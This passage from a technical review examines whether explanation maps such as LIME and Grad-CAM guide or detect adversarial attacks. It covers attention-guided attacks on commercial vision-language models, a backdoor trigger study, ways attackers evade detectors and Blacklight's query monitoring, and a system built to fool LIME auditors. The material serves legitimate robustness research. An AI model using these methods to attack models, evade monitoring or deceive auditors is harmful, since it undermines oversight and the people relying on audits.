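Like LIME, Greedy-AS draws random sets of pixels and fits a regression to find out how much each pixel contributes. The outcome it uses is the size of the smallest successful attack, whereas LIME uses the model's probability. Greedy-AS then adds the best 5% of pixels to the set and repeats the regression. A simpler version that tested each addition separately scored 58.45 on the top pixels of ImageNet pictures, worse than random. Interactions between pixels seem to matter as much for vulnerability as for importance.

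Greedy-AS is useful for evaluating other maps but is a poor way to plan an attack. It needs white-box access, repeatedly runs an attack to decide where to attack, and took about 136 seconds per ImageNet image. The plain gradient took 0.02 seconds, and the two methods' scores on the top pixels did not differ statistically significantly.

A tester with score-based access can instead apply Saliency Attack's up-and-down test to each superpixel, which takes 120 queries for 60 superpixels. The test would rank B above A in the linear example, but would miss the region with mixed signs unless the tester split it into smaller pieces.

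### Planting a perturbation in a known place

The true reason for a network's prediction is usually unknown, so it is hard to judge whether an explanation is correct. Researchers can create a case where the reason is known by changing one region of an image until the label flips. They can then check whether the explanation highlights that region.

Göpfert and colleagues used their 608 localised examples for such a test. They had made these from 112 photographs by attacking up to ten regions in each, always aiming for the label "wolf spider". For each example, they took the top one to 20 superpixels from LIME and the same number of pixels from two gradient-based maps. They ranked the three methods by how well these pixels overlapped the attacked region. LIME's average rank was 1.36, compared with 2.06 for guided backpropagation and 2.58 for the plain gradient map.

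The ranks show which method did best, but not how much of the region it found. Göpfert and colleagues plot the overlap itself for only one picture. The measure probably also favours LIME, because the attacked regions were connected patches, which LIME selects, while gradient maps select scattered pixels. However, LIME used a different segmentation from the attack, so it could almost never match a region exactly.

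They attacked at most ten regions in each of 112 photographs, so they made no more than 1,120 attempts, of which at least 54% succeeded. They chose the regions by size, without using the model, and each attack had to produce one particular label. Many ordinary regions are therefore vulnerable to an attacker with white-box access and no strict size limit, whether or not an explanation marks those regions as important.

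LIME did worse in Praher, Prinz and colleagues' *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021). They attacked a network that detects singing in short excerpts of music. The network takes a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is at each moment, which they divided into 20 rectangular segments. LIME used the same segments and 8,192 samples per explanation, many more than its default.

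LIME located obvious changes much more reliably than faint adversarial perturbations. Praher and colleagues drew shapes on spectrograms until the network wrongly detected singing, and in their examples LIME marked the altered parts. With adversarial perturbations, when a change to one segment was enough to flip the label, LIME ranked that segment first in fewer than half of the excerpts, compared with 5% for random guessing.

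They also tested LIME's choices by adding back only part of each perturbation to the clean excerpt. If LIME had found the responsible segments, restoring the perturbation there should have flipped the label again. The table shows how often this happened with LIME's top three segments and with all segments with positive scores. For the last column, they chose the same number of segments as in the column before it, but took those with the strongest perturbation.

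| Original label, new label | Attack made on | LIME's top three | LIME's positive segments | Strongest segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No singing, singing | Sound wave | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| No singing, singing | Spectrogram | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Singing, no singing | Sound wave | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Singing, no singing | Spectrogram | 32% | 44% | 55% |

The failures probably occurred because LIME measures a segment's whole contribution to the score, rather than only the change made by the perturbation. Hiding a segment removes the original sound as well as the perturbation. If the perturbation raised the score from 0.48 to 0.53, past the threshold of 0.51, another segment that contributed 0.20 would rightly have a higher LIME score, even though that segment was there before the attack. Poor segmentation can't explain the failures, because LIME's segments matched the planted ones exactly,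 and sampling noise is an unlikely cause with so many samples and only 20 segments.

This also helps reconcile the two studies. The singing detector has only two labels, and an excerpt can contain strong evidence for both. A garden photograph contains little evidence for "wolf spider" until an attacker adds it, so hiding the attacked region should lower that label's probability more clearly. The studies also judged LIME by different standards, since one compared it with other methods and the other checked whether its explanations were correct.

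The surrogate's R² was only slightly higher on average when LIME found the planted segment than when it missed it, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. A tester therefore can't use a high R² as evidence that the mask is in the right place.

He and colleagues trained a backdoor into a network, so that it returned a chosen label whenever a picture contained a small trigger pattern. They saved the network at regular intervals during training. As the trigger gained influence, a correct explanation should have covered more of it. In one example on ResNet18, the correlation between the trigger's influence and how much of it the explanation covered was 0.979 for a gradient-based map and 0.607 for LIME. LIME's correlation may be lower partly because a superpixel includes or misses a small trigger all at once, which makes the coverage rise in jumps. A single example can't establish which method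 is generally better.

Another limitation of planted tests is that they use explanations of images that have already been altered, whereas an attacker has to choose a region from the explanation of the clean image. LIME could therefore find every planted perturbation and still be a poor guide to where to place a new one.

### Attention hotspots in vision-language models

Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the link between a map and vulnerability more directly, although without LIME, in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. They attacked models that describe pictures in words. These models give each patch of a picture an attention weight, which controls how much that patch contributes to the model's internal calculations.

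Kwak and colleagues sampled regions of an image, changed each one by a single gradient step, and recorded how far the step moved the attack towards its goal. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the step tended to have a larger effect in regions with more attention, and they found the same tendency in other models. A tester could run this check on a LIME map by using LIME scores in place of attention weights.

Attacking the region with the most attention also moved attention towards the next most prominent regions. A simple formula predicted these shifts with a correlation of 0.409, which is far too strong to be chance in this sample but accounts for only about 17% of the variation.

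The SAGA attack uses one attention map from Qwen3-VL-8B to order 30 regions, or hotspots. It runs ten steps on each, starting with those that have the most attention and moving to broader ones. The gradients come from three other open models, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target's internals. The main competing attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, use the same three models but choose locations at random. Every attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255, and it succeeded if a separate language model judged the target's description to be close enough to the attacker's chosen text.

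| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 35% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35% | 36% | 42% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 44% | 45% | 59% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62% | 65% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17% | 18% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% | 42% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52% | 53% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 57% | 62% | 65% |

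SAGA beat the better of the two random-location attacks on all ten models, by 2 to 16 percentage points. Its average change per value was about 15% smaller than M-Attack's, so it didn't succeed by making a stronger perturbation. This is better evidence for using a map than most of the image-classifier results, because the competing attacks used the same source models and the same limit on each change as SAGA.

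The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the attention map, because SAGA also follows a fixed order and gradually enlarges its regions. Running the same schedule with a shuffled attention map would separate these effects. The later hotspots can also cover large parts of the picture, so the result supports spending more effort on prominent regions but doesn't support leaving the rest unchanged.

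It is unclear how far the result carries over to LIME. Attention weights come from inside a model and don't depend on a fill colour, so they avoid the error in the example with regions A and B. They also don't measure the effect of removing a region.

### Vision transformers and adversarially trained models

The image-classifier tests with control regions all used ordinary convolutional networks. Xiang and colleagues tested Inception-v3, as did Dai and colleagues, and Hsieh and colleagues tested a ResNet on photographs. The nearest evidence for vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, comes from the vision-language study. It took its gradients from three vision transformers but didn't test an image classifier.

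The evidence also doesn't cover masked attacks on models trained on adversarial examples. Oe and colleagues attacked many defended models with superpixels, but without a mask. Adversarial training reduces a model's sensitivity to faint changes, and the remaining sensitivity may be concentrated in the regions that affect the prediction when hidden. If so, an explanation would be a better guide on a defended model than on an undefended one. It could also be a worse guide, if the attacker needs to perturb the whole image to have enough effect. Comparing explained regions with random regions of equal size would help decide between these possibilities. Until then, the 25-point gap from Inception-v3 can't be assumed to hold for defended models.

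### Signs that the mask is in the wrong place

The following results suggest that an explained region isn't the most vulnerable one, or that the experiment can't tell:

- Random regions of the same size succeed as often and need changes no larger than the mask does. The map may be too noisy, or the model's sensitivity may be spread across the picture.
- The complement works as well as the mask. The model may have other evidence for the label, or the attack may be adding evidence for a new one. If the complement is much larger, its size could also be the reason.
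- Hiding the region lowers the output sharply, but an attack inside it needs unusually large changes. The region may differ greatly from the fill colour, or the model may be so confident that small changes have little effect.
- The mask helps when pixels turn white but not at the intended limit. The experiment has measured something closer to removal than to a faint perturbation.
- A region with a score near zero turns out to be easy to attack. Its colour may match the fill, or its pixels may have opposite effects that cancel when the whole region disappears.
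- The mask works for untargeted attacks but fails for targeted ones, which may need evidence somewhere else.
- A mask from a reference model works on that model but not on the target, which may rely on different parts of the picture.
- LIME misses a perturbation planted in a known region. The region may be much smaller than a superpixel, or the evidence that was already in the picture may outweigh the change that flipped the label.

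## Using explanations to detect and resist localised attacks

Defenders mainly either explain each incoming image and reject those with suspicious maps, or use maps during training to find regions the network shouldn't depend on. Planted-perturbation tests show that LIME often misses the altered region, but a detector only has to recognise that the map is unusual, not find the perturbation.

### Why an attacked picture might have an unusual map

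Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that a network labels it "cat". Saliency maps of real cat photographs usually highlight the cat's head or body. The altered photograph contains no cat, so its map should look different from those of clean pictures with the same label. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) started from the premise that a network that gives a wrong label also has a wrong saliency map, and trained a classifier to detect attacks from pictures and their maps together.

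*Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) applies the idea to handwritten digits. For each digit, an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it) learns only from the gradient maps of clean pictures, so the defender doesn't need to know the attack in advance. The autoencoder for "3" should rebuild a typical map of a "3" well and an unusual one badly, so a large error suggests an attack.

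Attacks don't always visibly change an explanation. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, attacked ImageNet photographs with three gradient attacks and compared the saliency maps before and after. With every method except their own, the maps looked the same. They argue that the scores of different labels can depend on the same pixels, so they subtract one label's map from another's to show what separates the two. On a photograph of a vulture, their map covered the bird's head before an attack changed the label to "kite", and the wings afterwards. Gu and Tresp compared the maps by eye, so a detector might still find statistical differences they couldn't see.

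Localised attacks on the main object may be especially hard to detect from the position of the highlighted region. If an attacker changes a few patches on a dog's face so that the classifier predicts another breed, the highlighted regions for both labels may centre on the face. A conspicuous patch in the background should move the highlighted region further.

### Checking a label against its own map

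*Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses Grad-CAM to test whether a predicted label is stable. The detector computes the saliency map for that label, blends it into the image, and runs the result through the network again. Highlighting the evidence for a label should leave a clean image's label unchanged, so the detector flags any image whose label changes.

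They also tried subtracting an average brightness from each colour channel before the second prediction. People can still recognise an object after this shift, but the shift may disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. The table shows results on ImageNet for FGSM and C&W. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean pictures that the detector flags. Ye and colleagues don't list this rate, but they report how many clean pictures keep their label, and the rest are false alarms.

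| Network | Change before the second prediction | False alarms | FGSM detected | C&W detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Map at 10% strength | 5.2% | 18.4% | 30.4% |
| VGG16 | Map at 50% strength | 30.5% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| VGG16 | Brightness shift only | 6.3% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| VGG16 | Brightness shift, map at 10% | 6.3% | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| ResNet50 | Map at 10% strength | 14.8% | 22.2% | 27.2% |
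| ResNet50 | Map at 50% strength | 76.3% | 83.3% | 77.2% |
| ResNet50 | Brightness shift only | 7.4% | 88.2% | 68.5% |
| ResNet50 | Brightness shift, map at 10% | 6.4% | 89.2% | 72.8% |

The map on its own was a poor detector. At 50% strength on ResNet50, it flagged 77.2% of C&W examples and 76.3% of clean pictures, so it barely distinguished between the two. Most of the combined detector's performance came from the brightness shift. Adding the map raised detection of C&W by four to six percentage points without causing more false alarms, but barely affected detection of FGSM.

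In another version, Ye and colleagues swapped the red and blue channels instead of shifting the brightness. Adding a faint map on VGG16 in this version lowered the detection of C&W attacks from 53.6% to 47.8%. The explanation therefore improved detection in some combinations and reduced it in others.

### Measuring the spread of occlusion scores

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019; presented at the AAAI conference in 2020) measures how widely the importance scores vary, regardless of where the high scores are. This could work even when the map of an attacked picture looks normal. The detector uses occlusion with a fill of 0 to score individual values instead of superpixels, then computes the interquartile range of the scores (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Attacked pictures usually have a wider range than clean ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that attacks push pictures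 into an unstable area near the decision boundary, where hiding a single value has a larger effect.

An attacker can weaken this signal by altering the picture further until the network is confident in the wrong label. ML-LOO therefore also measures how hiding each value affects neurons in the middle layers, where signs of uncertainty often remain. It calculates the spread of these effects for each neuron, then uses logistic regression to combine the spreads into one score.

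For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 adversarial examples and the 1,000 clean images they came from, then tested it on another 1,000 of each. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at two fixed false-alarm rates. DeepFool is a gradient-based attack that looks for a small L2 change.

| Attack | ResNet, 1% false alarms | ResNet, 5% | DenseNet, 1% false alarms | DenseNet, 5% |
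|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 86% | 98% | 33% | 84% |
| PGD | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| FGSM | 82% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepFool | 89% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Boundary Attack | 92% | 99% | 31% | 89% |
| Saliency map attack | 46% | 82% | 12% | 72% |

The saliency map attack by Papernot and colleagues was the hardest to detect on both networks. It changes only a few pixels, so it is the closest of the six to a localised attack, although those pixels need not be adjacent. At a 5% false alarm rate on the ResNet, ML-LOO detected 82% of the attack's examples, while a rival detector that analyses the network's hidden layers detected 98%. One attack of this kind is too few to tell whether ML-LOO performs poorly on localised perturbations in general.

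The detector is also slow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so hiding them one at a time takes over 3,000 evaluations of the network for each image, and larger images need many more. Hiding superpixels instead would be much faster, but it would produce far fewer scores, and their spread may not reveal an attack.

Testing a detector on the attacks it was trained on gives it an advantage. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023), which combines detectors based on several explanation methods, therefore separates "vaccinated" tests, where the training and test attacks match, from "unvaccinated" tests, where they differ. Yang and colleagues say ML-LOO also transfers to attacks missing from its training data, but the rates in the table are for matching attacks.

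### Why detection rates need false-alarm rates

Most pictures a detector processes in use are probably clean, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 pictures are adversarial. A detector with an 86% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 86 of them but also flags 999 clean pictures, so only about one in 13 flagged pictures is an attack.

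AmI, a 2018 detector of adversarial attacks on face recognition, strengthens the neurons linked to features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and flags a face if the predicted label changes. Its published detection rates were 85% to 98%. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) could reproduce these rates only by retuning one setting for different attacks. With the default value, the rates were 19% to 66%. The original test set contained only attacked pictures, so it couldn't measure how many clean ones the detector would flag.

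Ma and Ye then made AmI more sensitive. It flagged all 1,320 pictures on which a C&W attack had fooled the network, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 on which the attack had failed. Its perfect detection rate is misleading because it hardly separated successful attacks from failed ones, although flagging a failed attack isn't necessarily a mistake.

### How Saliency Attack fared against general detectors

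Dai and colleagues tested localised perturbations against two detectors that don't use explanations. The first, Feature Squeezing, reduces the number of colours in a picture and smooths it, then compares the network's predictions before and after. A large difference suggests that the label depended on fine details an attacker might have added. The second detector is a classifier adapted from a network designed to find messages hidden in pictures. Dai and colleagues trained it on clean pictures and examples from all seven attacks in the table, then tested it on 1,000 new samples.

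| Attack | Flagged by Feature Squeezing | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency Attack | 21.2% | 50.4% |
| Square Attack | 47.8% | 85.4% |
| Square Attack, masked | 26.1% | 63.1% |
| Moon and colleagues | 33.3% | 89.7% |
| Moon and colleagues, masked | 29.7% | 67.6% |
| TVDBA | 26.5% | 61.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 64.5% | 68.0% |

Both detectors flagged Saliency Attack least often. Its mask seems to explain much of its advantage over Square Attack, because Square Attack's detection rates fell by about 22 percentage points on both detectors when it was confined to the salient object. A mask leaves fewer altered pixels to detect, so a random mask of the same size might have helped too.

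Dai and colleagues interpret the classifier's 50.4% detection rate as random guessing. This is correct only if the classifier also flags about half of all clean pictures. If it flags 5% of them, it is about ten times as likely to flag an example from Saliency Attack as a clean picture, and a defender would find it useful. They don't report the false-alarm rate for either detector.

They also call the figure an "accuracy/detection rate", but accuracy and detection rate are different measures. If 50.4% is the accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, the detection rate is less than one percentage point above the false-alarm rate, and the classifier is almost useless against Saliency Attack at that threshold. If 50.4% is the detection rate, the classifier's usefulness depends on the false-alarm rate.

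If the same classifier and threshold were used for all the attacks, the false-alarm rate is the same in every row, so the attacks can be compared without knowing that rate, and Saliency Attack was harder to detect than the rest. The ranking is also evidence against the suggestion by Dai and colleagues that the classifier had trouble learning. If one classifier handled all seven attacks, it had learned enough to flag nearly 90% of the examples from the attack by Moon and colleagues.

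Feature Squeezing may have done worse than its 21.2% detection rate suggests. Ye and colleagues ran it with the same filter settings on VGG16, and it changed the label of 21.4% of clean pictures. If it behaved the same way in Dai and colleagues' test, it flagged Saliency Attack's examples no more often than clean pictures. But that test used Inception-v3 and may have had a different rule for flagging pictures, so the match could be a coincidence.

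### Training with LIME

Instead of rejecting suspicious pictures, a defender can try to make the network harder to fool. Nayyem, Rakin and Wang (2024), in *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement*, use LIME to look for features that make a network vulnerable, then retrain it to depend on them less. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 in the usual way and compute LIME maps.
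2. Flag a feature as "spurious" if it has a high LIME score, if the output has a large gradient there, or if its LIME score varies a lot between altered copies of the picture.
3. Set the flagged features to zero in the training pictures.
4. Retrain the network with a penalty on its gradients at the flagged features, and add adversarial examples made with FGSM.
5. Compute new maps and repeat.

The retraining step minimises

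L = L_task + α · L_adv + λ · L_reg,

where L_task is the usual error on the training pictures, L_adv is the error on the adversarial examples, and L_reg is the average squared gradient at the flagged features. The settings α and λ control how much the last two terms matter.

Nayyem and colleagues want to remove irrelevant features such as background artefacts, but their formula flags any feature with a high enough LIME score, including parts of the object itself. They also describe computing the maps on test images. If they did this in their experiments, information from the test set could have influenced training.

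A successor paper, *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, January 2026), tries to fix the first problem by comparing the ResNet-18 with a trained ResNet-50. It treats a feature as irrelevant if only the ResNet-18 relies on it. This check could miss a shortcut that both networks learned from the same data, such as the snow behind the wolves. The paper's final flagging formula also omits the comparison. The algorithm does compute the maps on training data.

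The table gives the accuracy reported in 2024 before and after refinement. PGD took 40 steps.

| Dataset and attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | about 87% | about 85% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.03 | 2.81% | 39.15% |
| CIFAR-100, no attack | about 61% | about 55% |
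| CIFAR-100, FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 30.41% | 43.55% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 11.38% | 24.62% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 27.61% | 41.41% |

Refinement made both networks much more robust and slightly less accurate on clean pictures. The 2026 paper doesn't independently confirm these results, because its CIFAR-10 figures match the earlier ones to two decimal places and probably come from the same runs. On CIFAR-100, its figures for PGD at ε = 0.01 differ slightly, with accuracy rising from 23.06% to 41.96%.

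Both papers also report results on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and other corruptions, but these results are hard to believe. In the 2024 paper, the refined network is around 70% accurate on corrupted pictures without an attack, but 90.72% accurate under PGD on pictures with altered brightness. An attack shouldn't raise accuracy by 20 points. The figures may come from different sets of pictures or different ways of counting errors.

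### Comparison with ordinary adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training uses adversarial examples with their correct labels, but no explanations. LIME-guided refinement includes this training in its L_adv term. Measuring what LIME adds would require training the same network on FGSM examples without the masks and the gradient penalty. Both papers instead compare the refined network only with one trained on clean images, so adversarial training could account for the whole improvement. The 2026 paper says that ablation studies (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) support the approach, but it doesn't show their results.

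In an earlier experiment, Moon and colleagues ran a 20-step PGD attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and about 53% of the pictures kept their correct label. At ε = 0.03, the refined ResNet-18 kept the correct label for about 46% of the pictures it had classified correctly before the attack. The networks and attack settings differ, so this doesn't show that refinement is worse, but it does mean that the refined network's results are unremarkable for a method that includes adversarial training.

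Wang, Uddin and colleagues tested masking without adversarial training in *Explainability-Driven Defense* (2025). They retrained a small network on pictures masked with Grad-CAM. One version blacked out the regions that mattered little to a ResNet-50, another blurred them, and a third faded regions that mattered more to the small network than to the ResNet-50. All three improved accuracy under FGSM, and blurring helped most under PGD. However, the researchers masked the test pictures as well as the training pictures and describe evaluating robustness on these masked sets, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary pictures. They also didn't test random masks, which would have shown whether the choice of region mattered.

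### What refinement might do against localised attacks

None of these training methods was tested against a localised attack. Refinement might even offer the least protection where such attacks concentrate their changes. If it works as intended, it makes the network less sensitive to the background but leaves it dependent on the object, so it would not hinder an attacker who perturbs only the object.

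The mathematical argument in the 2026 paper has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the change needed to fool the network, which has the form

smallest change ≥ margin / size of the gradient over the unflagged features,

where the margin is the correct label's lead over the runner-up. If the flagged features are in the background, the gradient in the formula is the one on the object. The bound therefore doesn't improve unless the object itself becomes less sensitive or the margin grows.

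The bound also treats the gradients at flagged features as zero, although training only makes them small. If the method flags half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and reduces each of their gradients to 0.01, an attacker who changes all the flagged values by 0.03 can still shift the score by about 0.46. The derivation assumes that the network is roughly linear near the image, so the result is an approximation and doesn't guarantee robustness.

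### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Against a detector, it has to change the predicted label without triggering the detector. This is a harder test than standard attacks, which are designed without considering the detector. For most explanation-based defences, nobody has reported trying it.

Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker with white-box access could fool both the classifier and the 2018 detector by Zhang and colleagues at once. They test their own detector, ML-LOO, on known attacks, attacks with different levels of confidence and an attack missing from the training data, but none of these was designed to evade it. Ye and colleagues test only FGSM and C&W, which they consider sufficient, although they acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the colour swap could get around it. Gu and Tresp explicitly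 assume that the attacker doesn't know their method.

In 2019, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini argued that AmI fails against C&W, using examples on which the original network and AmI's altered version make the same mistake. AmI can't detect such examples because it flags an input only when the two disagree. Ma and Ye found three of them and confirmed that AmI missed all three at its default setting. The more sensitive setting caught them but also flagged nearly everything else.

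The PGD tests of LIME-guided refinement were more demanding, because the attack used the gradients of the defended network itself. But penalising gradients can make them less useful to an attacker without making the network more robust. A gradient-free attack, such as block search, would help rule this out. If it succeeded more often than PGD under the same perturbation limit, the PGD results would have overstated the network's robustness. Neither paper reports such a test.

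### Explanations can change while the prediction stays the same

Detectors that read explanation maps also depend on those maps being trustworthy. Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, found that altered medical and everyday images can mislead explanation methods, including coarse ones such as LIME and Grad-CAM. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, studied CLIP models, which match images with text, and found that an image's explanation can change substantially while the prediction stays the same.

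A normal-looking explanation map is weak evidence that a picture is clean, and an unusual map doesn't prove that the label is wrong. An attacker might be able to hide an adversarial example by making its map look ordinary. They could also make correctly labelled pictures look suspicious, causing more false alarms until the defender loosened the threshold or switched off the detector.

Neither study tested a detector. Evading one may be harder than altering an explanation alone, because the attacker has to change the label and control the map at the same time. But Babadi and Karimipour also found that standard attacks on the prediction didn't shift the maps in the same way, even when those attacks changed the image much more. This result and the similar-looking maps that Gu and Tresp found suggest that some attacks could evade a map-based detector without being designed to.

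## Limiting the access that localisation depends on

An explanation-guided attack on an online service produces an unusual pattern of queries. LIME sends up to 1,000 versions of one photograph, each with about half its superpixels blanked out. The search for an adversarial perturbation then sends hundreds or thousands of near-copies with slightly different perturbations. Ordinary users rarely do either, so a service owner who logs queries can look for the attack while it is still running.

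### Blacklight and the detection of near-copies

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced this approach. Its detector uses a secret neural network to compare each query with earlier ones from the same account, and the service bans accounts whose queries are too alike. In *Blacklight* (2022), Li, Shan and colleagues found that attackers could get around the bans by switching accounts. On CIFAR-10, the detector took just over 50 queries to raise an alarm, and banning accounts didn't lower the success rate of any of the eight attacks tested.

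Their own defence, Blacklight, ignores accounts and compares each query with every stored one. Comparing the pictures directly would be too slow, because checking one ImageNet picture against a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight instead compares short fingerprints:

1. Add a secret random pattern to the pixel values and round the results to coarse levels, 50 apart on a scale from 0 to 255. This removes many faint changes.
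2. Write out the values row by row and cut them into overlapping fragments of 50 values, each starting one value after the last. A 224-by-224 colour picture gives 150,479 fragments.
3. Apply a one-way hash function to each fragment. Identical fragments always give the same number, but an attacker can't work back from the number to the fragment.
4. Sort the numbers and keep the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint.
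5. Compare the fingerprint with all the stored ones, and reject the query if it shares more than 25 numbers with any of them.

Two nearly identical pictures share most of their fragments, so their top 50 numbers are nearly the same. The hash function includes a secret value, so an attacker cannot predict which fragments the fingerprint will include. The owner clears the store every day or two.

Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 500 ImageNet pictures, with up to 100,000 queries each. The table shows six of the eight attacks, including NES and the block search by Moon and colleagues.

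| Attack | Model returns | Success without Blacklight | Queries flagged | Queries answered before the first flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% | 99.4% | 2 |
| NES | Labels | 20% | 98.2% | 2 |
| Moon and colleagues | Scores | 93% | 99.6% | 2 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 74% | 95.1% | 42 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Labels | 99% | 98.7% | 7 |
| SurFree | Labels | 100% | 97.6% | 7 |

When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded. After each rejection, an attacker could wait for Blacklight to clear its store, but with daily clearing the fastest attack on CIFAR-10 would take about three years. Blacklight also detected every run of a patch attack based on *Sparse-RS*, the only localised attack in the tests.

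### False alarms and later findings

Blacklight flagged 0.37% of a million ordinary ImageNet pictures. For Flickr photographs grouped by search keyword, the average was also 0.37%, with a range from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". For frames from videos of faces, the rate was 1.74%. Even at these low rates, a large service would reject many legitimate queries. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems process about 300 million images a day, and 0.37% of those is 1.1 million. They recommend rejecting individual queries instead of banning accounts, partly because a false alarm then does little harm.

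The Flickr and video tests left out exact duplicates, which would always match. On Flickr, they were about 1.3% of the pictures, more than three times the reported false-alarm rate. Instead of rejecting a duplicate, a service could return the answer it gave the first time, which would give an attacker no new information.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how Blacklight works. Most of these attacks failed, but Blacklight detected fewer of them when the attacker could make much larger changes to the image. With three times the usual limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images, it detected 75% of Boundary Attack runs and 55% of HopSkipJumpAttack runs. Lowering the matching threshold from 25 to 15 raised these rates to 100% and 80%, but gave a false-alarm rate of 0.74%.

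Later work reports weaknesses in this kind of defence. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that some label-only attacks are known to get past Blacklight, and that similar harmless queries, such as stills from a security camera, may trigger false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both problems to comparing queries one pair at a time. An attacker who knows about the defence can also try to make each query just different enough from the others to stay below the similarity threshold. In tests on malware detectors, *MalProtect* (2023) found that attacks evaded earlier query-history defences more than 60% of the time in most cases. A 0% success rate for attacks that ignore the defence therefore does not show that it would stop attacks designed to evade it.

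### How many hidden superpixels would still match

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on attacks but not on the masked pictures that LIME sends. Its matching rule nevertheless allows a rough estimate of what would happen. In the 2020 version of the paper by Li and colleagues, they prove an upper limit on the chance that two pictures match. If D of the N fragments differ, the chance is at most

Σₖ C(N − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50), summed over k from 26 to 50,

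where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance of drawing at least 26 shared fragments when picking 50 at random.

Suppose a 224-by-224 picture is divided into 60 square superpixels of equal size, each about 29 pixels wide. If the three colour values of each pixel are stored together, a fragment of 50 values covers about 17 pixels in one row. About 44% of fragments lie inside a single superpixel, and the other 56% cross into a second. The table compares masked copies with the intact picture, assuming that hiding a superpixel changes every fragment that touches it, including those partly in a neighbour.

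| Superpixels hidden | Fragments unchanged | Average shared numbers, out of 50 | Chance of a match, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 49 | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 75% | 38 | over 99% |
| 20 | 54% | 27 | 66% |
| 30 | 36% | 18 | 1% |

By this estimate, Blacklight would stop occlusion almost immediately, because all but the first of its queries would match an earlier one.

A typical LIME copy hides about 30 superpixels and would probably not match the intact picture. But Blacklight also compares the copies with each other. Two copies look the same wherever both show a superpixel or both fill it with its mean colour, which happens for about half the superpixels on average, though some pairs agree on many more. Given this variation, two random copies would match about 4% of the time. Once Blacklight had stored 100 copies, a new one would almost certainly match at least one, so LIME might get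 answers to only a few dozen of its 1,000 queries.

Real pictures could give a different result. Superpixels have irregular outlines, so more fragments would cross a boundary and fewer copies would match. But filling a smooth sky with its mean colour may leave the rounded values almost unchanged, which would make matches more common. Running LIME on a few hundred photographs against a copy of Blacklight would show which effect is stronger.

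### Recognising a masked picture on its own

A service may not need a query history to detect LIME, because the altered copies that LIME submits look different from the images the model normally receives. Each copy contains dozens of large patches of perfectly uniform colour with irregular outlines, which photographs rarely contain.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how the owner of a biased model could use this difference to deceive an auditor. They worked with tables of personal data, where LIME makes its samples by adding random noise to each feature. They made similar samples, mixed them with real records, and trained a random forest to tell the two apart. The finished system had the form

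e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where f is the biased model and ψ a harmless one. Real people received the biased decisions, while LIME mostly saw the answers of the harmless model.

In one test, f predicted whether a defendant would reoffend from race alone, and ψ used an artificial feature unrelated to race. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) reports that the deception shifted LIME's explanation to the unrelated feature in every case, although the system's decisions on real records were as biased as before.

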